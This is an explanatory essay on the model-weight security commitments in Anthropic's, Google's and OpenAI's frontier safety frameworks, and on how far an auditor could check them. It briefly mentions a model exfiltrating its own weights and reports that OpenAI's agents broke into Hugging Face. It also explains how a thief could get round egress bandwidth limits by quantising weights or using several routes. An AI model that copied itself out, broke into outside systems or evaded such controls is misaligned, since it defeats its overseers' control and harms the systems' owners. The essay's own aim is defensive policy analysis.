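# Model-weight security commitments in frontier safety frameworks: their wording and whether they can be checked

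## Model weights and the three frameworks that promise to protect them

An AI model of the kind behind Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT is stored as a very large collection of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, in small steps, until calculations using them produce useful text or code. The weights hold most of what the developer's spending on computing time has produced. Anyone with a copy, enough suitable chips and the software to load it can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Copying weights out of a company's systems without permission is called *exfiltration*. The culprit might be a hacker, a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or an *insider*, meaning someone whose job or contract gives or could give them access to the developer's systems.

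Three large developers have published policies in which they promise to protect their model weights. Such a policy, called a *frontier safety framework*, sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. The three are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from its laboratory Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). All three began as voluntary documents. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish something similar, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the third version of its policy.

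### Why stolen weights defeat the other safeguards

Most protections against misuse sit between the user and the model. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection it was building, and the description is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the RSP. Access controls would determine who could use the model and on what terms. Classifiers (models that look for dangerous content) would check prompts and answers in real time, and Anthropic could cut an answer short. Other classifiers would check the traffic more thoroughly later. A response team would look for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and patch them.

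All of this depends on the model running where Anthropic can monitor it. Someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere leaves these layers out. The copy keeps the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can change that habit by further training. Google gives this as its reason for protecting weights, saying that their release or unauthorised modification may let people remove any safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model". A developer can ban an account or patch a jailbreak within the day, but it cannot repair or recall a stolen copy.

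Google also mentions a stranger case, in which the model exfiltrates itself, and expects the same security measures to help there.

### Why the duty begins at a capability threshold

Tight security is expensive and, probably more importantly, takes up researchers' time, since the people who improve a model have to work with its weights. The frameworks therefore require it only once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a specified level of dangerous ability. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has two grades, High and Critical. The thresholds concern extreme harms. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

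Google explains its trade-offs for each threshold. For a model that gives real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it recommends fairly modest security, reasoning that the people who would gain most from such help have few resources and are unlikely to be skilled thieves. This reasoning holds only if the people who steal the weights are the ones who use them. A capable group could steal the weights and leak them, and Google itself lists a leak among the dangers. For a model that could do the work of any of Google's own teams of AI researchers at about the same cost, it recommends far stronger security, because a thief with enough computing power might use the copy to build much more capable systems quickly.

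A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, which may be long before launch, while safeguards against misuse matter once outsiders can use the model. OpenAI therefore requires security controls for a High model while it is still under development, and misuse safeguards only before deployment. In AI self-improvement, one of the three areas OpenAI tracks, security controls are the only safeguard that the High threshold requires. Google also attaches its security condition to further development as well as to deployment.

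The scheme's weak point is that someone has to judge when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. In such cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. The other two companies also allow a margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, and OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

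### The RAND scale

The usual measure of how strongly model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They sorted attackers into five groups by *operational capacity* (OC) and defined five matching *security levels* (SL). A developer at a given level should be able to stop the group with the same number and any lower-numbered group.

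| Security level | Strongest attacker group it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | OC5: the most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues judged SL5, the top level of the scale, "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this passage among its reasons for rewriting its own policy. Google bases its levels on the scale's goals, but not its concrete measures, and adds a "Security Level 2+", which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. OpenAI instead aligns its controls with general information-security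 standards such as ISO 27001.

### Where the duty sits in each framework

| Developer and text | What triggers the duty | What it requires | Who decides | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.3 | Capability thresholds, including one for novel chemical or biological weapons and one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | The mitigations that Anthropic plans to pursue whatever others do, and security goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic, which grades its own progress; outside experts review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances | The Roadmap goals do not bind; Risk Reports are to address gaps between Anthropic's security and what it recommends for the whole industry |
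| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A Critical Capability Level in CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, or machine-learning research and development (R&D) | Level 2+ for the first three; level 3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress; level 4 for AI that automates the research; or other security that Google finds adequate | Google, through internal governance bodies that the framework does not name | The model fails Google's test of acceptable risk for further development or deployment |
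| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | At High, the security controls in an appendix; at Critical, a standard that OpenAI had still to write | OpenAI Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse | At High, no deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk; at Critical, a halt to development until the standard exists |

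OpenAI gives the most detail on who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reads a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which maps each route to severe harm to the controls against it. The group then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and may act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and can review decisions and call for reports. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the group and the committee a part in safety reviews, alongside newer procedures such as safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low).

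In Google's framework, the decisive step is what it calls a risk acceptance determination. A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level counts as acceptable if its weights have the recommended security, or if Google "otherwise" assesses the security as adequate. The framework also allows for releasing the weights openly if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, which would make protection against theft irrelevant.

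Anthropic's row is the hardest to fill in, because the duty changed its nature in 2026.

### What became of the ASL-3 Security Standard

Until February 2026, Anthropic used if-then commitments, which required it to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability. Each set had a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). The *ASL-3 Security Standard* was the requirement for protecting the weights of models that reached the first group of dangerous-capability thresholds. Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting the standard in October 2024. It last amended the standard on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy, by expanding the list of insiders the standard did not have to protect against.

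Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. It acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the point of the policy. The new version distinguishes between the mitigations Anthropic plans to pursue regardless of what other companies do and a more ambitious map from capabilities to mitigations, which it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic put security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects in information security. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them, and replaced that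 goal with more detailed ones.

The published ASL-3 Security Standard is therefore no longer in force, because it was part of version 2.2. It is less clear from Anthropic's announcements whether some of the standard's requirements remain as company plans. Anthropic did not address this when it presented version 3.0, and it did not mention the standard in any of its log entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3. The safeguards themselves evidently continued after version 2.2, since Anthropic wrote on the day of the rewrite that it had been working to improve its ASL-3 safeguards ever since it activated them in 2025. But outsiders can no longer assume that the old text describes Anthropic's current obligations.

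### Versions and dates

| Framework | Version | Date | Change or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Superseded |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Superseded |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Superseded; had split the AI R&D threshold in two |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Superseded; last text with the ASL-3 Security Standard in its old form |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Superseded; full rewrite |
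| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Superseded; clarified the AI R&D threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Superseded; more oversight for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | In force on 1 July 2026; revised the chemical and biological threshold |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Superseded |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Superseded |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Superseded |
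| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Latest confirmed text; raised three thresholds to level 2+ |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 1 (beta) | December 2023 | Superseded |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Latest confirmed text; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that can elect part of the company's board. Since version 3.2, it can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

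The three latest texts were not equally settled in the last months of 2026. The section on recent policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the AI R&D threshold, the chemical and biological threshold and the review of Risk Reports. These match the log's entries for 3.1 to 3.3, so 3.3 was probably still the newest text that month. There is only weak evidence that Google's version 3.1 was still current. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September the same change that version 3.1 had made. OpenAI's text is the least settled. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was already working on a replacement on 18 August, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

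### Which models the duty has covered

Anthropic was first, activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed under the same standard later that year, according to their system cards (the safety documents Anthropic publishes with its models). In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next AI R&D threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder.

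By November, Anthropic had changed its position and said that the company as a whole had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from a filing of 10 November with the US securities regulator. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic judged that this particular model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both can be true. But a duty that starts when "a model" meets the threshold is hard to apply if the company has met it and no single model has.

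In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High, in this case for biology and chemistry and again as a precaution. OpenAI classed no system as Critical, the higher grade, until 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* gave GPT-6 Astra that grade in cybersecurity.

Google's position is harder to state. It could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, had reached various thresholds, according to thezvi's summary of the frontier safety assessment in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The recommended security levels apply to models that have reached a Critical Capability Level, and being unable to rule that out falls short of declaring that the model has reached one.

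Companies also tighten security without citing a threshold. Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, in part to improve the safeguards around its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised its own standard for starting training.

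## What makes a security commitment checkable

A commitment is *checkable* if some identifiable observer could obtain evidence that settles whether the developer kept it. A figure such as Anthropic's 18,000 fixed security issues is not enough on its own, because a reader would also need to know how many issues there were to begin with and what number would have counted as failure.

A security commitment has to meet five conditions to be checkable. There has to be something to observe, such as a log entry. The pass condition has to be clear enough that two honest people looking at the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The commitment has to make clear which models, which of the systems holding copies of them, and which people it covers. It needs a starting date and, if the duty recurs, an interval. Finally, someone with access to the evidence has to be free to examine it.

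If a security commitment lacks a clear scope or a deadline, the developer can deny having broken it. After a theft, for example, it can say that the stolen copy was an unfinished version of the model, which a vaguely scoped commitment didn't cover. It can also say that a missing control is still planned if the commitment set no date for it.

A security commitment can be checkable without being adequate. A company could keep a promise to lock its front door every night while storing its weights on an open server. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which establishes whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk.

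### Who is looking

Whether a clause can be checked depends on who is checking. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. *Structural* information, such as published policies and organisation charts, shows how a company intends to govern itself. *Procedural* information includes internal reports and system documentation. *Operational* information, much of it from interviews with staff, shows whether people follow the procedures. *Technical* information comes from monitoring systems and code.

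The public sees the published structural information and very little else. It can tell when a developer fails to publish a document it promised, and it may hear about a theft if the company, the thief or a journalist reveals it, but it cannot check an access log for gaps.

An outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could in principle see all four kinds, but the company decides how much to show. In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues outline, the auditor sees only structural sources and would learn little more about how the weights are protected than an attentive member of the public could. Only their "comprehensive" version includes technical evidence. Knowing that an auditor has reviewed a company is therefore of little use without knowing what the auditor saw.

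The developer's own staff are closest to the evidence, but they do not all see the same things. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know things that almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and most employees, does not. An engineer who runs the access system can notice colleagues skipping approvals, while a director depends on what is included in the board papers. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, but they may also censor themselves.

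### Four kinds of clause

Security clauses come in four kinds, and each requires different evidence. The examples here are from companies other than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

A *named control* is a specific measure that is either in place or not. For example, Amazon names the encryption standard it uses (AES-256 GCM) and the certification level of its key-management service. An auditor with technical access could confirm both in about an afternoon.

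An *outcome standard* promises a result without specifying how the company will achieve it. The Emirati company G42 undertakes to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights of certain models. This is a much bigger commitment than promising to encrypt the weights, and it is much harder to test. If a company hires people to attack its systems and they get the weights, that is strong evidence that its security falls short of the standard. If they fail, a better team might still have succeeded. Even a real theft would not prove that the company had missed the standard, because a highly unlikely event can still happen.

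A *process duty* commits the company to carrying out an activity or producing a document. For example, G42 promises an external audit of its compliance every year. Anyone who can see the audit reports can check that there is one for each year.

An *adequacy judgment* is a clause that the developer satisfies by judging its own security sufficient. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues read, xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An auditor could ask whether xAI believed its standards were appropriate, but would have nothing to compare those standards with.

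A process duty can look like a named control because both describe things that staff do, but only a control directly obstructs a thief. A company that promises a yearly review of its access rules keeps that promise even if the review finds the rules ineffective. An outcome standard and an adequacy judgment can differ by a few words. An outsider can test a commitment to "security sufficient to stop a criminal gang", while "security that we consider sufficient to stop a criminal gang" requires only the company's opinion. If the company must also write that opinion down, it takes on a process duty as well, and an auditor can confirm that the document exists without learning whether the opinion is right.

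To make vague clauses easier to audit, Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could translate a framework into a list of controls and check each one, or into a list of processes and grade how mature each is. This works well when the framework already contains controls or processes. For an outcome standard or an adequacy judgment, someone must first choose controls as a proxy, and most of the judgment goes into that choice. The company could pass every check on the list and still not do what it promised.

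### Verbs and lists

Wording also determines whether a framework makes a commitment at all. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and uses rules to decide when a change in wording changes a commitment. These rules are just as useful for reading a single version. Zhu ranks verbs on four levels, and the ordinary meaning of the words determines what would break each kind of commitment.

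| Rung | Wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | must, will, commit to, or a plain statement of practice ("we encrypt weights") | Not doing it |
| Second | intend to, aim to, expect to | Never having tried, which is hard to prove |
| Third | may, could, consider | Practically nothing |
| Lowest | recommend, encourage | Nothing |

Zhu treats "we encrypt weights" the same as "we will encrypt weights", because a description of practice in a policy document reads as a standing commitment. A developer might object that it was only describing what it did that month. Zhu excludes reports of a particular past evaluation, which describe one occasion and don't commit the company to anything.

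A checkable commitment needs both a binding verb and a specific action. "We will protect weights appropriately" uses the strongest kind of verb but is too vague for anyone to check, while "we may require two people to approve access" names a specific control without committing the company to use it. Some clauses are weak in both respects. When Google revised its framework in September 2025, it replaced a statement that it "will" update its safety cases with one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Zhu counts as a weakening.

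The wording that introduces a list also affects what a company has promised. Suppose a company writes that it restricts access to weights, "including by two-person approval and hardware keys". Under Zhu's rule, it must do at least those two things. If it writes "such as" or "for example" instead, the measures are only examples, and the company could drop both while still restricting access in some other way. Zhu's rules do not mention "may include", but since "may" is permissive, the sensible reading is that the company has promised none of the listed measures.

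Zhu took the distinction between mandatory and permissive verbs from *Reading Law*, a manual of legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and the rule on lists is consistent with the same book. A court would not necessarily read a safety framework the same way. The evidence that the rules work is also limited, because language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the texts. Repeated runs of the models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker (0.90 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the rules are at least clear enough to apply consistently.

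### From "appropriately" to a clause a company could fail

An invented example shows what each of the five elements adds and what its drawbacks are. Suppose a developer writes, "We protect weights appropriately." The developer meets this commitment as long as it believes its protection is appropriate. Even a theft would not prove a breach, because the developer could say that its protection was appropriate but the thief was exceptionally capable.

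The company now says that a second person must approve any copying of the weights, which is something that can be observed. Attackers learn that one bribed employee or one stolen password will not be enough, and that it would be worth finding out who the approvers are. The company has also committed itself to a specific technique. If its engineers later build something better, it has to either keep the old approvals or revise the published text, and a revision may look like a weakening of the commitment.

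An auditor still could not fail the company, because "approve" is vague. A manager might approve a year of a colleague's copying in advance. So the company adds a pass condition that requires someone other than the requester to log a separate approval for each copy before the copying starts. This tells attackers little more, but it makes the company much less flexible. If a storage system begins to fail and the only engineer on duty copies the weights to save them, the company has broken its commitment. It could add an exception for emergencies, but it would have to define "emergency" so that the exception didn't cover every awkward case.

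The next part of the commitment is its scope. The rule will cover every model that has reached a stated capability threshold, every stored copy of its weights, including unfinished versions and copies on rented servers, and all employees and contractors. A public inventory of the systems that hold weights would help thieves, so the company would probably publish only the categories and show the inventory to the auditor in confidence. The public then could not tell whether the inventory is complete. Researchers who copy weights many times a day will lose the most flexibility, and the owners of the rented servers will also have to accept the rule.

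The company then commits to applying the rule from the day it finds that a model has reached the threshold, and to keeping the log for two years. An attacker who knows the start date also knows that copying the weights was easier the day before. But the company can no longer say that the control is still being put in place.

Finally it lets in an observer. The finished clause might read:

> From the day we find that a model has reached the threshold, no employee or contractor will copy any version of its weights from any system unless a second person has already approved that copy in the log. We keep the log for two years. Each year an outside auditor compares it with the storage systems' own records of copying and publishes the result.

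The approval log has to be compared with the storage records because the log lists only the copies that people got approved. If the storage systems recorded 412 copies in a year and the log holds approvals for 409 of them, the company has failed to meet its commitment for three copies, regardless of what anyone considers appropriate.

Giving an auditor access is probably the step that puts secrecy at most risk. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers may learn enough about a company's security to find its weak points. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, by their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to get into cloud storage belonging to the bank Capital One. They think such abuse is unlikely and suggest ordinary precautions,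 such as vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. They also argue that the net effect on security could be positive, because a review may find weaknesses that the company can then fix. The review would still require fees and staff time, which could be too much for a small company.

Even a perfect audit would miss a thief who broke into the storage systems and copied the weights without leaving a record. The promise "We prevent theft by criminal groups" would have covered that theft, but the company instead chose a promise that an auditor could check by comparing two lists.

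### How earlier assessments scored the wording

Most frameworks mention weight security, but a mention is little evidence that anyone can check the commitment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed the 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 11 address weight security. The exception is the framework from Naver, a South Korean company. The 11 include xAI's, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 0% for its security measures.

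Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework has nothing on the criterion, 50% means it has a decent amount but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Discretionary wording loses marks, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". On some criteria, though, a company can earn credit for outside auditing instead. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

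The overall scores are low. The median is 18%, with Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, but a company that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%. Their scores on the criteria closest to weight security are more informative here:

| Criterion | Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google (version 3.0) | Highest of the 12 |
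|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the level of security that each capability threshold requires | 50% | 10% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| States that level in quantitative terms | 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% (Google) |
| Defines the security measures precisely | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% (Amazon) |
| Offers proof that the measures are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% (Amazon) |
| Has outsiders verify that they are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
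| Protects and encourages staff who report problems | 90% | 25% | 0% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |

Google set a level of protection for each threshold but gave few measures for reaching it. OpenAI described its measures for High models in some detail but, as Stelling and colleagues put it, declined to state what would count as sufficient. An auditor could therefore check OpenAI's measures without learning whether together they are sufficient, and would know what level of protection Google was aiming for but not which measures to look for. Outside verification is weak everywhere. The last row matters because employees are often the only people who can see a breach, and they are less likely to report one if they could lose their jobs for it.

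These scores measure how fully a framework covers a point, which is related to checkability but different from it. Google scored 50% for quantitative thresholds because it refers to RAND's security levels, but someone still has to check whether its security meets them. The Anthropic and Google texts in the table are out of date. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, helped G42 write its framework, which received one of the highest scores. They also publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

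Stelling and colleagues' main warning is that a framework's text may not match the company's practice. Without independent auditing, they write, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with strong security and a thin framework from one with a detailed framework that it does not follow. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Outsiders could notice that failure because the model card was supposed to be public, but they would not notice a missing approval in an access log.

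## Clauses that name specific controls

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all name specific measures for protecting model weights, but they promise few of them. One such measure is requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic published a plan for this in 2024 and said in 2025 that the system was running. OpenAI says only that access "may require additional approvals". Google says in a footnote that one of its higher security levels may include preventing "unilateral access".

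A measure is *promised* if the company says it must or will use it, *expected* if the company only predicts that it will, *planned* if the company describes an intention without binding itself to it, and *illustrated* if the company mentions it only as an example. A measure is *reported* if the company says it is already in place. An auditor can check whether a report was true when it was made, but the company breaks no promise if it later removes the measure.

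### What Anthropic promised and what it expected

The last version of the ASL-3 Security Standard is in section 4.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In firm language, Anthropic listed criteria that it "will need to satisfy" to show that its weights were well protected. Most of the specific measures come under the criterion of following industry-standard security frameworks and extending them as needed, and they fall into three areas. For each area, Anthropic described what it had to do, then added a sentence beginning "We expect this will include a combination of".

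| Area | What Anthropic required of itself | What it expected this to include |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeters and access | Strong perimeters and access controls around sensitive assets | Physical security, encryption, cloud security, infrastructure policy, access management, minimising and monitoring access to weights |
| Lifecycle security | Securing the systems and software used to develop models, so that only trusted code and hardware is used | Software inventory, supply chain security, artifact integrity, binary authorisation, hardware procurement, secure research development lifecycle |
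| Monitoring | Effective monitoring, tests for vulnerabilities, traps for attackers | Endpoint patching, product security testing, log management, asset monitoring, deception of intruders |

Anthropic promised none of the 17 items in the right-hand column, because "expect" makes each list a prediction and "a combination of" means that any single item could be left out. If Anthropic had left its weights unencrypted, it could have said that its combination didn't need encryption. Many of the items are also more like topics than controls. An auditor could look for binary authorisation, which lets a computer run only approved programs, but "cloud security" could mean almost anything.

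The commitments in the middle column are binding, but most are too broad for Anthropic to break. The commitment to set decoys as traps is an exception, because an auditor who found none could have concluded that Anthropic had broken it. "Only trusted code" would also have been a demanding commitment if Anthropic had defined "trusted".

Anthropic used firmer language for the weaker ASL-2 Security Standard, its baseline for all models, than for ASL-3. In an appendix to the same policy, it said that strict protocols "must" regulate copies of weights on company networks and limit storage to approved, restricted systems. An auditor could ask for the list of approved systems and search for copies elsewhere. Anthropic did not repeat this rule in the ASL-3 text. The rule probably still applied, because Anthropic described its ASL-3 measures as building on the ASL-2 ones, but readers have to infer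 this.

### Could a headcount refute the staffing clause?

Anthropic gave a number for only one measure, staffing. It expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Read literally, this is a forecast, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise if it had met the standard with 3% of its staff.

Anthropic later treated the clause as a commitment, not just a forecast. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when it launched Claude Opus 4, it put the share at 5.2% and said that this fulfilled "this commitment to resourcing". So it seems fair to ask what would have counted as failing to meet the commitment.

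The answer depends on who is counted, and Anthropic defined neither "dedicated" nor "security-adjacent". An engineer who maintains the access system clearly belongs in the total. An IT technician who sets up laptops, a compliance lawyer, or a researcher who tests whether Claude can hack might also belong. A guard who works for an outside firm isn't an employee. The activation report's text describes the 5.2% as people in "security and security-adjacent roles", but its summary table describes them as the staff of "security".

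The margin was small. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52, so reclassifying three would lower the share to 4.9%. "Roughly" would cover that, and perhaps 4%, but the clause sets no lower limit. A headcount could refute the claim only if the share was very low, say 1%, even on a generous definition of who counts. An auditor would therefore need to settle the definition before counting, and would then ask for a list of the people included, with their duties and hours.

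The share can also fall without anyone leaving the security team. If a company doubles its staff but hires nobody for security, 5.2% becomes 2.6%. The clause sets no date for a recount, though elsewhere in version 2.2 Anthropic committed to re-approving its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, which would have been a natural time to count again.

### The October 2024 list

Anthropic had already published a far more specific list on 15 October 2024. It has 17 headings, most of them followed by instructions that a security team could follow. To protect weights, the team was to remove all persistent, high-privilege access. An employee who needed the weights would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Access would then be temporary and limited to the permissions needed for the task.

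Several of the other measures are just as concrete:

- Every *endpoint*, meaning a device such as a laptop or phone, would run only approved software.
- Researchers would get tools that let them do their work without direct access to the weights.
- Engineers would define all new production infrastructure in code, and the security team would review changes to it.
- Anthropic would set up *honeypots*, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch, including fake model weights.
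- Specialists would sweep the offices for hidden surveillance equipment.

Much of this list is specific enough for an auditor to check. A single unprotected laptop would violate "every endpoint", and an auditor could open a fake set of weights to see whether the alarm goes off. But Anthropic called the list a "non-binding" description of its plans. It also said that many of the measures were already in place, without saying which, so nobody could use the list to show that a particular measure was missing.

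Anthropic published the list on the day it introduced version 2.0 of its policy. According to the changelog, that version made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and stopped detailing specific safeguards, so that Anthropic could adapt them more easily. As a result, Anthropic named specific controls on a non-binding web page rather than in its binding policy.

### How the main reported controls work

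By May 2025, Anthropic had put more than 100 new controls in place for the ASL-3 standard, according to the activation report. The report describes only a selection and explains four in some detail.

*Two-party control* is a working system that implements the October plan for access to weights. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must authorise the request when the employee makes it, so no one can approve a year of requests in advance. The system then grants access for a limited period and withdraws it automatically.

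Anthropic did not say how long the access lasts or who may act as the second person. Its description covers only access by employees, but the servers that answer users' questions also have to load the weights, presumably without anyone approving each request. A thief who controlled one of these servers might not need to go through the approval system, so an auditor would have to ask what protects the weights there.

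*Egress bandwidth controls* limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. The idea is to make use of the fact that weights are very large. If the weights have size $S$ and data can leave at a maximum rate $r$, copying them out takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{r}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 million megabits.

| Maximum outbound rate | Time to copy out one terabyte |
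|---|---|
| 10,000 megabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

The limit helps only if the security team can notice and stop the transfer before it finishes. If that takes time $d$, the limit has to satisfy $r < S/d$. In this example, a team that needs a full day would have to keep the rate below about 93 megabits per second, so a limit of 100 would be slightly too high. The thief can also make $S$ smaller. Storing each number in the model in a quarter of the usual number of bits cuts the copying time to a quarter but makes the copy slightly worse, which a thief may accept. Using several routes at once would also help the thief, unless the limit applies to their combined traffic. The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

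Anthropic called this control "preliminary" and experimental. It expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time", which implies that it hadn't reached them when it activated the standard. The work had already helped by making Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case those become necessary. It did not publish the limit, so an auditor would need to see the current rate, the exceptions to it and the result of a test transfer.

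*Binary allowlisting*, Anthropic's name in this report for binary authorisation, lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic said that this, combined with software that watches for suspicious behaviour on each device, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A more sophisticated attacker might misuse a program that is already on the list. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to cover every endpoint, but in May 2025 it said only that it had "implemented binary allowlisting mechanisms". An auditor could check whether any devices were left out by comparing the company's device inventory with the list of devices enforcing the rule.

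The last of the four, *change management*, is meant to stop an attacker from inserting harmful code into the systems that hold or guard the weights. Each change must carry a cryptographic signature that ties it to the submitter's key. Named teams own the most critical parts of the code, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude helps review routine changes. An auditor could easily check the signature rule by looking for unsigned changes in the relevant code, but the rule on additional reviews is harder to check because Anthropic did not say which changes need them.

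Anthropic described many other measures only briefly because security professionals already know them. These measures include encryption, network segmentation, central logging of security events, honeypots and the secure destruction of storage media. Anthropic used its firmest wording for partner companies that run its models on their own systems. These partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including nine that Anthropic lists, such as audit logging and approval of access for model deployments. An auditor could begin by checking whether the contracts contain all nine.

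The activation report is good evidence that these systems existed in May 2025, but weaker evidence that they covered everything. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some people or systems could evidently still get around some of the controls. Anthropic also said it might change the measures, or turn them off if it found that a model had not crossed the threshold.

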